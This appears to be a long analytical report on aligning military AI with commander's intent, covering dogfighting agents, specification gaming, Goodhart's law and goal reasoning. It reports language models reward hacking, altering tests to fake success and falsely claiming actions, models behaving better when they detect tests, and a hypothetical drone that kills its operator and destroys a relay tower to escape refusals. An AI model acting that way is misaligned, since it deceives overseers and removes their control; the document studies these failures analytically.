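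The ACE agents needed people for the same kind of reasoning. During early flights, pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed too fast when lining up a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to range. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training as a constraint, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. A human wingman could have taken the same advice over the radio, along with the reason for it, and applied it to other manoeuvres the same day.

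The ACE flights are good evidence that learned agents constrained by hard limits can follow a list of rules in a narrow task. They do not show that the agents understand what the rules are for, because no public test put an agent in a situation where following a rule would not have served its purpose. The agents also did not need to know the purpose of a sortie, since it was always the same.

### Dodging missiles

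The next well-documented tests, called Have Remy, took place over Edwards in autumn 2025. Students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. They randomized the simulated conditions from run to run, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had practised. Agents trained this way are less likely to depend on a quirk of one simulator, which was Javorsek's worry about Falco.

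Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and that the best moved up to more realistic simulations. At least five reached the roughly half-dozen live flights, which used simulated missiles. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew then took over.

Pilots would recognise most of the manoeuvres. In one case, though, the agent went left by banking right and pushing, instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats as the jet swung through an outside turn into a dive. Lieutenant James Wang, who was on one of the flights, called it "extremely nauseating." Lockheed's OJ Sanchez told Defense One (2026) that the aircraft had responded "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive."

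Both descriptions may be right. If the manoeuvre evades the missile, it matters little that the pilot gets sick, and an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to consider. But a commander who needs the pilot fit to fight a minute later might prefer a slightly less effective manoeuvre, and an agent could take that preference into account only if its training had included it. The participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over from simulation to flight. They did not publish a success rate, and some of the missiles were impossible to evade.

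### Real sensors and uncertain information

All of this was easier because the agents had good information. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things missing from flights on the X-62A. But in tests in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights.

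DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) is meant to go much further. In July 2026 DARPA announced the programme's first flight of an agent in an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running the programme, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information, whereas AIR's will have the same sensors and the same information gaps as human pilots. The agents will start with dogfights, move on to longer ranges, then fight in teams of two and later four. They will also face electronic warfare. DARPA has put more than $132 million into the programme.

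AIR should be a better test of intent than ACE was. With perfect information, an agent can check a separation rule by reading off a distance, but when the radar is jammed and the contact might be a friendly aircraft, it has to judge how sure it is and how much harm a mistake would do. In DARPA (2026), Valpiani says that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

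### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force plans to move AIR's agents into its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Without waiting for those agents, it chose Shield AI in February 2026 to supply mission autonomy for the aircraft (Singsit, 2026, *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*). Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of them in formation on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). A few weeks earlier, an F-22 pilot had directed one in flight. By December the prototypes from both manufacturers, Anduril and General Atomics, had completed live-fire tests, and a further validation event was expected that month, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

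Shield AI's co-founder, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone in 2024 that with such software, aircraft without a remote pilot or communications "can execute the commander's intent." The published flights support a more modest claim. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the F-22 pilot gave the wingman "high-level directives," so a human who knew the purpose of the flight could issue new ones. Testing Tseng's claim, like testing the orchestrator's, would require an order that goes out of date, this time after the link has been cut.

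## Meeting the objective while defeating its purpose

An uncrewed wingman that has lost its link can act only on the goal in its software, which may differ slightly from the commander's. Small differences can matter a lot, because training and planning software searches for whatever scores best, including actions nobody anticipated. AI safety researchers have studied this problem for years, mostly in games, robotics and office tasks. Their concepts explain many, but not all, of the failures that worry armed forces.

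### Wrong scores and wrong lessons

Specification gaming is meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. When the objective is a training reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp to the raters, so it earned good ratings.

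Gustavsson's formal end state for the airport had the same weakness, because it required an absence of reports when the commander wanted an absence of danger. (Whether Falco's head-on gun attacks also belong here depends on what the commander thinks the aircraft is worth.)

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained on a correct objective pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In the standard example, which CNAS also describes, an agent is trained to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training run, so training didn't favour either goal.

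An engineer can tell the two failures apart by checking what score the bad behaviour would earn under the original formula. The arm's trick earned high ratings, so the ratings were flawed and the engineer has to correct the score. The agent that misses the coin earns nothing, so the formula was fine. Its training courses were too alike, and the engineer has to vary them.

Suppose engineers reward surveillance drones for warning of any force that could reach the bridge, which is what the platoon wants. If the simulated enemy always takes the north road, the drones may learn to watch only that road. Adding a few runs in which the enemy uses the ford may not be enough. If the enemy uses the ford in 1 percent of runs, a policy that always watches the road can earn 99 percent of the best possible score, so the training software has little to correct.

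The military literature sometimes confuses goal misgeneralization with a badly specified reward. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example of goal misgeneralization in which designers reward a system for decisions that are "coherent with existing doctrine," and it then performs poorly against an enemy using irregular tactics. But a decision that follows doctrine and loses would still earn a high score under that reward. More varied training would not solve the problem, because the designers rewarded conformity when they wanted success. CNAS likewise classifies systems trained for tactical success without regard for escalation as cases of misgeneralization, when the more likely fault is that the score leaves escalation out.

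### When a good measure stops working

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the drones near the bridge photograph many vehicles, and their software has to choose how many reports to send to the battalion. Each report has an independent 20 percent chance of showing the enemy column. An officer has to read the reports, and each one lowers the chance of getting through the pile in time by 5 percentage points. Engineers score the software on the chance that it reports the column, but the commander cares about the chance that the battalion learns of it in time. With *n* reports, these are

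$$\text{score}=1-0.8^{n},\qquad \text{true value}=(1-0.8^{n})\Big(1-\frac{n}{20}\Big)$$

| Reports sent | Score: column reported | Officer finishes in time | True value: battalion warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.70 | **0.52** |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Up to six reports, the score and the true value rise together. Engineers who tested only cautious settings would see the two match perfectly and conclude that the score was a good stand-in for what the commander wanted. Beyond six reports, the score keeps improving while the battalion becomes less likely to get a warning, and at 20 reports the software is useless despite an almost perfect score.

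More capable software makes this problem worse. A drone whose slow radio can send only six reports does as well as possible under the flawed score, but a faster radio ruins its performance. CNAS treats this as a basic difference between misalignment and ordinary unreliability. Improving an unreliable system helps, but improving one that pursues the wrong objective can increase the damage.

An engineer could add the officer's reading time to the score, but only after noticing that it matters. A cruder protection is to cap the number of reports. With a cap of eight, the chance of a warning would stay at 0.50 even though the score is still wrong. Such limits are useful because the person setting them doesn't need to know exactly how the score will fail.

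### Trying and succeeding

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do." Researchers call this property intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader ideas about AI that is good for the world.

On this definition, an aligned system can still fail. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. The assistant is wrong about H's tastes, but it is trying to get H what H wants. Better knowledge would make it more useful but not more aligned. An aligned assistant would also decide when to ask H by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is, and how annoying the question would be.

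Most of the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment who departed from their commander's intent were presumably aligned in this sense. They were trying to do what the battalion commander wanted, but misjudged it. The definition also helps with the opposite case, in which the result is right by coincidence. Three company commanders misread the information but happened to give the answer their commander wanted. Similarly, a drone might drift over to the ford because its software favours well-lit places, and happen to photograph the enemy column. The mission would succeed although nothing in the drone was directed at the commander's purpose, and testers who record only outcomes would count it as a pass.

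"Trying" is hard to define for a machine, as Christiano acknowledged. The objective that training optimised doesn't determine what the machine is trying to do. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but most people aren't trying to have descendants most of the time. Asking whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants hardly makes sense for the dogfighting agent PHANG-MAN, which has no representation of an operator who wants anything. The question makes more sense for a language model that reads a commander's instruction and writes a plan.

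Other researchers objected that the definition makes some serious problems look like mere lack of skill, including the problem of defending people's wishes against manipulation by others. A drone that obeys a forged recall order counts as aligned because it is trying to do what its commander wants, even though the commander loses the drone.

A deeper objection is that people often have no settled intent for a machine to align with. Their wishes conflict, and the problem is worse in institutions, where several people with different wishes may each have some claim to be in charge. Any instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the machine has to use its own judgement or ask for clarification. The answer contains new ambiguities, and at some point the machine has to stop asking. To resolve every trade-off as the operator would on reflection, it would need something close to a full account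 of the operator's values. Some critics therefore think that a system aligned only with people's intentions must either become aligned with their values or go wrong.

Defenders reply that they mean only following a particular person's current instructions as that person meant them. This is more plausible for a drone on a two-hour mission than for a general assistant that may work for someone for years.

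Military practice also helps, because a commander has to form an intent, write it down and sign it. But the written intent is often less settled than it looks. Only eight of the 35 statements Klein examined included the higher-level goals. Shattuck's battalion commanders also accepted three answers that were substantially different from what they had expected, which suggests that their intent covered a range of acceptable actions, part of which they discovered only when they saw the answers. A machine could serve such an intent by staying well inside the range and asking about cases near the edge while it still has a communications link.

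### Reward hacking in language models

Until late 2024, AI companies mostly improved language models by training them to predict text. They have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for completing a task such as fixing a program. This kind of training can directly reinforce any trick that gets a task marked as complete.

According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, both released in 2025, had strong tendencies to hack their rewards, although later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. Also in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered a coding task's tests so that it appeared to have succeeded, sometimes despite instructions not to. In conversations that resembled real use, GPT-5, released the same year, sometimes claimed to have taken actions that its written reasoning showed it had not taken.

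Occasional faked results may be acceptable when a programmer will run the code anyway. But if an orchestrator assigns 1,000 tasks a day and its models fake one result in 200, the commander receives about five false reports of success a day, with no indication of which ones they are.

Tests may also understate the problem, because models behave better when they detect a test. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

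Anthropic also found in 2025 that models that learn to hack rewards in one setting can become more prone to sabotage and deception in others. The effect weakened when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. CNAS's explanation is that the model then did not learn to see itself as breaking rules, so it did not start breaking other rules. If that explanation is right, what a model learns from an exploit depends partly on whether its instructions permitted the exploit.

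All of those models are more than a year old, so their rates of misbehaviour are a poor guide to the newest ones. But even a rare failure to report honestly could matter a great deal to a commander. A false or incomplete account of the work is often a minor fault in an office and a serious one in mission command, which depends on subordinates reporting when they cannot do what they were told. Suppose the battalion thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an enemy column is heading for the ford. A drone that would spot such a column 90 percent of the time reports that it has seen nothing. The chance falls to

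$$\frac{0.3\times0.1}{0.3\times0.1+0.7}\approx 0.04$$

That is below the 5 percent at which moving another drone to look became worthwhile in the earlier example. But if fog covered the ford and the drone did not mention it, the report is useless and the chance is still 30 percent. The battalion should then send another drone but doesn't know that it should, because the report "nothing seen" is the same, and true, in both cases.

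### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known military example of specification gaming is a simulation that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone training in simulation. It earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. In his account, the drone therefore killed the operator. After the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

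The story spread around the world within days. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson said on 2 June that the service had run no such simulation. According to the correction reproduced by the podcast Law and the Future of War, Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome."

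The drone scenario is a useful thought experiment about penalties. The trainers wanted the drone to respect the operator's decisions, but they penalised only one way of escaping them and left every other way open. They could penalise more of these, but they would have to think of each one.

The story also depends on an easily missed assumption. Suppose ten missile sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them.

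| Design | Points with the operator in contact | Points after cutting the operator off |
|---|---|---|
| Drone may fire unless the operator forbids it | 70 | 100 |
| Drone may fire only if the operator approves | 70 | 0 |
| Drone may fire unless forbidden, and earns 10 points for obeying a refusal | 100 | 100 |

Destroying the tower benefits the drone only under the first design, in which silence counts as permission. If the drone needs approval for each attack, cutting the link ends its chance to earn points. This is a good reason to require approval for weapons, but the drone can still game the scoring. If it earns points only for approved attacks, it benefits from making doubtful targets look convincing, much as the robotic arm benefited from looking as if it had grasped something. Under the third design, it could propose targets that the operator is certain to refuse and earn points for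 not attacking them.

To learn this attack by trial and error, a drone would also need a simulator that contained an operator and a tower, let the drone attack them, and correctly modeled how the attacks would affect its orders. Many simulators would not meet these requirements. A planner built on a language model could produce such a plan without practice, because it has learned from text what radio towers do. Hamilton's story shows that a plausible scoring rule can reward an attack on one's own side, but it is not evidence that any drone has learned to make such an attack, or of how often one would.

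Wood (2023) argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that even if a simulation of this kind had really taken place, it would not have been a reason to abandon such weapons, because engineers run tests to find these faults. That is right as long as the fault appears in the test, which is less certain for models that can tell when they are being tested.

Wood is less convincing when he suggests that the drone was at least reaching towards disciplined initiative, although he calls it clearly a failure. The drone in the story ignores an order and attacks its own side to complete a narrow task. It shows initiative, but in a way that defeats the purpose the task was supposed to serve.

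### Two military analyses

Most of the evidence of reward hacking comes from ordinary office work and coding. CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely in war, because combat produces situations unlike those in training and the enemy tries to create more of them. It also notes that developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces sometimes need them to withhold information, deceive an enemy or support the use of force. A model has to learn when such behaviour is authorised without behaving the same way towards its own operators.

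A more speculative part of the argument is that stories about military AI attacking its operators, presumably now including Hamilton's, might influence the models that armed forces use. Fiction about AI that turns on people seems to make models slightly more likely to misbehave. CNAS acknowledges that research is limited on whether a military setting makes misbehaviour more common, and recommends that the government build realistic environments to test this. It also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model's mistaken goal does not spread through the whole force.

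The Pentagon openly accepted some of the risk in its January 2026 AI strategy, stating that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This judgement could be reasonable for a tool whose mistakes people can see and correct, but it is harder to defend for a system that looks fine until the situation changes.

The IAPS memo concerns decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend targets or courses of action to people. A human makes the final decision, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has already shaped it by choosing what to show that person. This is their reply to the idea that decision-support systems are safer than autonomous weapons.

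One of their examples is a system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Suppose analysts give it one point for each confirmed target. In an hour it can confirm six supply trucks, each worth 1 unit to the commander, or search for an air-defence radar worth 20, with a 50 percent chance of confirming it. The trucks earn 6 points and the radar search earns an average of 0.5, so the system looks for trucks, even though the radar search is worth an average of 10 units to the commander and the trucks only 6. An officer who checks the resulting list will find that every truck on it is genuine, but will have no particular reason to look for the missing radar.

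Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a system may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by understating the likely harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They base these warnings on failures that researchers have observed in experiments, and they do not document a military operation in which one occurred. Their memo therefore gives more support for testing for such failures than for any estimate of how common they are.

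### What developers ask of their models

Two large developers have recently published guidance on how a model should weigh the wording of an instruction against its purpose. Both documents concern general-purpose models rather than drones, but they address the choice a drone would face at the bridge.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. The version of 29 October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent the first of five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

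OpenAI's updated Model Spec, quoted at length by the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, where its abilities would be most useful. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and let the person decide. The model should also not get around a prohibition indirectly or by delegating to another system. This rule would prohibit the attack on Hamilton's communication tower even if no one had listed towers as off limits.

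OpenAI's Model Spec uses an order of authority to settle conflicts between instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Like a military chain of command, this order determines whose instruction prevails, but it does not give the subordinate the higher commander's purpose to act on, as nested intent does. OpenAI is wary of giving its models such a purpose. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue independently.

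Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

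Suppose the ford lies inside the neighbouring unit's airspace, which the drones may not enter. Under Microsoft's draft, a drone should stay out, as a good lieutenant would, even if it cannot see the ford from where it is. OpenAI's guidance would lead to much the same result, though the drone might first look for a view of the ford from outside the boundary.

Now suppose the ford is in open airspace and the only obstacle is the drone's order to watch the north road. No rule forbids the drone from leaving, but its task no longer serves its purpose. Microsoft's preference for failing a task doesn't help much here, because the drone can carry out the task perfectly. Under OpenAI's guidance, the drone would tell the platoon leader about the column and ask whether to follow it. If jamming has cut the link, the drone can't ask, and the order's wording and purpose require different actions. The U.S.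 Army's answer is to act within the commander's intent. A machine could do that only if someone had marked which parts of its instructions were rules and which were only the expected method.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that the new version merges misaligned goals and errors of execution, which the old version separated. The old categories did not quite match Christiano's distinction, since OpenAI counted the deletion of desktop files as a misaligned goal, while Christiano would probably call it an honest misunderstanding. An armed force investigating an accident would want to know whether a misunderstanding or a wrong goal caused it, because better information might correct the first but not the second.

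Both documents describe what the companies want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### How far the parallel with mission command holds

Neither commanders nor AI developers can write instructions that cover everything. Both rely on unstated context and on measures that stand in for what they care about. People game such measures, as AI systems do. During the Vietnam War, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to inflate the counts. Before issuing an order, armed forces could reasonably ask, as AI researchers do, how someone could satisfy it and still leave the commander worse off.

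In war, unlike in most of the experiments, an opponent chooses the situation. Nobody moved the coin to exploit the agent that ran to the right. An enemy who worked out how the drones' software picks its reports could drive trucks around as decoys. If that cut each report's chance of showing the real column from 20 to 5 percent, the battalion's chance of a timely warning with six reports would fall from 0.52 to 0.19, and no other number of reports would raise it above 0.21. This could happen even if the software were pursuing exactly the right goal. Human scouts fall for decoys too, but a trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software.

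Commander's intent also differs from Christiano's definition of alignment because it is limited by law. His definition refers only to what the operator wants, so a perfectly aligned system would help a commander who wanted to shell a hospital. But the law of war binds the commander too, and a soldier has to refuse a clearly unlawful order. A military system would therefore need obligations that do not depend on its operator's wishes. The boundaries that OpenAI sets above its users are similar in form, but they are company policy, which is not a substitute for law.

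Human subordinates also have reasons outside the written order to serve the commander's intent. A lieutenant has gone through the same training as other officers, may die if the plan fails, and will have to answer to the battalion commander afterwards. Military law includes catch-all offences, so a court can punish conduct that no regulation mentions. By contrast, a penalty in a reward function covers only what its formula measures, and it works by changing the policy during training. The prospect of a penalty does not deter a drone that is flying with a fixed policy.

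But soldiers who expect to be punished for reporting bad news learn to keep it quiet. CNAS warns that, similarly, training models to suppress signs of bad intent in the reasoning they write out before acting may hide the behaviour without removing it. If an armed force rejects every model whose reasoning mentions breaking a rule, developers will have an incentive to supply models that don't mention it.

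## Acting when the situation departs from the plan

A drone that has the right goal and reports honestly can still be useless when its orders no longer fit the situation. To respond as a good subordinate would, it has to notice the change, explain it, judge whether its current goal still serves the commander's purpose, and choose a new goal if it doesn't. It then has to decide whether to act, wait, ask or stop. Researchers have written software for all of these steps, but they have given the least attention to the judgement about purpose.

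### A ship in a training simulator

Goal reasoning is a machine's ability to notice that its current goal no longer makes sense and to choose another. Much of the research goes back to ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an agent that Molineaux, Klenk and Aha built and described in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010). ARTUE commanded a ship in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the University of Southern California developed and that naval officers train on, according to *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009).

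McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, describe the three scenarios. In one, the ship is identifying nearby vessels when a hidden submarine attacks. In another, it is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm develops, so it has to find shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, it hunts a mine-laying submarine and also has to sweep the mines.

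*Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes four steps that ARTUE repeats. After each action, ARTUE compares what the ship observes with what the planner predicted. If the two differ, it searches for events that would explain the difference. It then uses hand-written rules to generate new goals and give each a priority, and pursues the one with the highest priority.

In the 2010 experiment ARTUE performed well, and each component contributed. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) later compared ARTUE with software that planned once in advance and software that replanned after every surprise. ARTUE beat both when a scenario required reasoning about things the agent could not see, or offered an opportunity outside its mission. The enemy column at the ford is such a case. A drone that could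 only replan would keep watching the north road, though it might find a better angle.

### Noticing a change

To notice a change, software needs a prediction to compare with its sensor readings. If the prediction were exact, every gust of wind would trigger an alarm, so engineers usually allow a range. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes an underwater vehicle that worked this way during a mock mine survey. A simulated surface vessel passed nearby. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it carried on. If it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that a hostile vessel was searching for it, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey when the pings stopped.

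The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay. The water was calm, though, and the designers had already programmed the software with what pings meant and how to respond to them.

Even a good detector of changes in the situation is likely to raise a false alarm during a long mission. If a drone's software has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each minute, the chance of at least one during a two-hour watch is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. Suppose something important changes on 10 of 100 such missions, and the detector catches nine of those changes. The commander then gets genuine alarms on nine missions and false alarms on about 70. A drone that abandoned its task at every alarm would finish fewer than a third of its missions.

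DARPA set up the research programme SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to develop agents that could cope with changes their designers had not foreseen. Some teams invented novelties, and others built agents to handle them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the eight levels at which a novelty could occur: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. At the bridge, an unfamiliar type of truck would be a new object, and a flood that closed the ford would be a new event. An enemy who decided to destroy the bridge instead of crossing it would have a new goal, which a camera might not reveal until too late.

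In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) set out to map military surprises onto a general classification of this kind, so that the Navy could test the programme's agents in relevant settings. They planned to measure whether an agent detects a novelty, characterises it and accommodates it. One of SAIL-ON's contests showed that these are separate abilities.

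Each trial in the contest consisted of 100 games of Monopoly against three standard opponents. At some point in the trial, the evaluators changed the game and left the change in place. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one agent performed under three families of changes. The table gives the hardest version of each.

| Condition | Agent detected the change | Agent won | Best rival detection rate | Best rival win rate |
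|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 76% | – | 64% |
| Hard change, family 1 | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Hard change, family 2 | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Hard change, family 3 | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

How often the agent detected a change was a poor guide to how well it coped. It detected the change in family 1 more often than the one in family 3, yet it won only 29 percent of games after the family 1 change and 82 percent after the family 3 change. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent, so the change in family 1 removed almost all of the agent's advantage. A rival team won more of those games, even though no rival detected more than a quarter of the changes.

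### Explaining it

The same observation can call for different responses depending on its cause. If the north road still appears empty, the enemy may be late, the camera may have failed, or the column may have gone another way.

ARTUE's explanation software starts with a record of what the agent did and observed, then looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that makes the record consistent. In the version Molineaux and Aha built in 2014, adding a familiar event or changing an assumption about the starting conditions carries a penalty of 1. Dropping a rule the agent learned earlier carries a penalty of 5, and assuming an unknown event carries a penalty of 10. The software will therefore make as many as nine ordinary assumptions rather than assume that something outside its model has happened. This is sensible when most events are familiar, but it favours an enemy who tries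 something new.

When the software infers an unknown event, it learns a rule for predicting the event by comparing situations that may have triggered it with those that did not. These rules helped the agent complete its navigation tasks more efficiently. But the agent learned the rules between scenarios, and a drone over a bridge may see a new enemy tactic only once.

*AI Autonomy* (2022) suggests that an agent should take a low-risk default action if it cannot characterise a novelty. It also describes agents that learn by trying actions when their confidence is low and checking the results. Such trial and error suits the paper's example of a hotel greeting robot better than it suits a drone, because a wrong action may destroy the drone.

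A language model might propose the ford even if no one had listed it. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) uses a language model in a loop that makes a plan, carries it out and checks progress against a description of the scene drawn from the robot's sensors. But the paper describes responding to unexpected events, while staying safe and consistent with the plan, as "still rather hard in practice."

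### Choosing another goal

Aha summarises a formal model of goal reasoning by Michael Cox. At its centre is a function that takes the current situation *s* and the current goal *g* and returns a goal *g*′, which may be the same one:

$$\beta(s,g)\rightarrow g'$$

The commander's larger purpose is not a separate input to this formula. It can affect the choice only if a designer has built it into β or the goals. ARTUE's designers wrote rules such as one that adds the goal of destroying a submarine when it attacks. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues point out that ARTUE has no formal basis for deciding whether an anomaly is a problem, meaning that the agent must respond to it to meet its goals.

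An agent could make this judgement if it stored the reason for each goal. If the best explanation for the camera footage were that the enemy had left the north road, the agent would look for another goal that served the same purpose of warning the convoy.

Aha also describes the tactical battle manager, an air-combat agent that comes somewhat closer to using a commander's priorities. Its goals are sets of target values for several desires, such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy's movements. It looks for a new goal when, for example, its predictions fail, an enemy gets onto its flank or a better target appears. It then simulates candidate plans and picks the one that should best satisfy the goal.

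In 200 simulated battles of four aircraft against four, the battle manager won 165 and lost 5 against an agent that former fighter pilots helped design. Against a simplified version of itself, it won 127 and lost 50. These results are strong evidence that the whole design fights well, but they were scored by which team was destroyed, so they do not show whether a commander would have approved of the new goals.

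McKenney and Ruml doubt that an agent needs separate software for goals at all. ARTUE did worse without its goal-reasoning component, but removing the carburettor from an engine doesn't prove that every engine needs one. They give their agent a single goal, to minimise cost, and a planner that imagines many versions of the world. For each possible action *a*, the planner calculates

$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c(w_i,a)+C_H(w_i')\big]$$

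Here *w*ᵢ is one of *N* imagined worlds that fit the observations so far, *c* is the immediate cost of the action, and *C*_H is the lowest cost achievable over the next *H* moves from the resulting situation. The planner takes the action with the lowest average cost.

McKenney and Ruml tested this on a naval game in which a warship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines on a grid of 49 cells. The warship lost 1 point for each move, 40 if it was destroyed, and 80 for each cargo ship lost. With 30 imagined worlds and a horizon of five moves, the planner did better than ships that stayed put, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route or reacted to attacks. Only a planner that knew where the submarines were did better. The warship began to patrol without being told to.

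The experiment shows that a planner can manage without a goal-reasoning module, but it did not include ARTUE, so it does not show that the planner does as well as one. The method also has a weakness in reconnaissance, because it plans within each imagined world as if the submarines' locations were known. It therefore assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is to reveal where they are.

This design is attractive for commander's intent because it treats patrolling only as a means of keeping costs low. The warship can stop patrolling whenever another action has a lower cost, without first deciding that its goal is obsolete. But someone has to set the costs, and if the cargo stopped mattering halfway through, the planner would go on protecting it at 80 points a ship.

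### Corbett's fallback

The simplest response to a lost link is to fall back on key tasks loaded before launch, which requires none of this reasoning. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Corbett imagines drones searching for high-value enemy systems so that artillery can fire on them. When jamming cuts off the operators, each drone visits a series of target areas in order and uses object recognition to look for anything on its list. If the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too, the drone works out its position from motion sensors and a map it builds as it flies.

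When a drone finds a target without a link to its operator, it estimates the coordinates. To deliver them, it flies back to where it lost the link, then on towards the operator until the connection returns. The operator can then give it the same intent again or a new version. Corbett thinks that the necessary technology exists but that no military drone yet combines all of it.

This is contingency planning, in which a person foresaw that the link might fail and wrote down what to do. It would be very useful, and a commander would know in advance what the drone was going to do. But losing the link can trigger this response even when the plan is working perfectly, and nothing on board checks whether the key tasks still serve the end state. If friendly troops have already captured one of the target areas, the drone will still go there and search it.

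At the bridge, the fallback works only if someone put the ford on the list. A drone that sees the column turn towards an unlisted ford has found no listed target in a listed area, so it does not fly back. Its designers could program it to report anything unusual, but then it would need a way to determine what is unusual enough to justify leaving its position.

### Whether to act or wait

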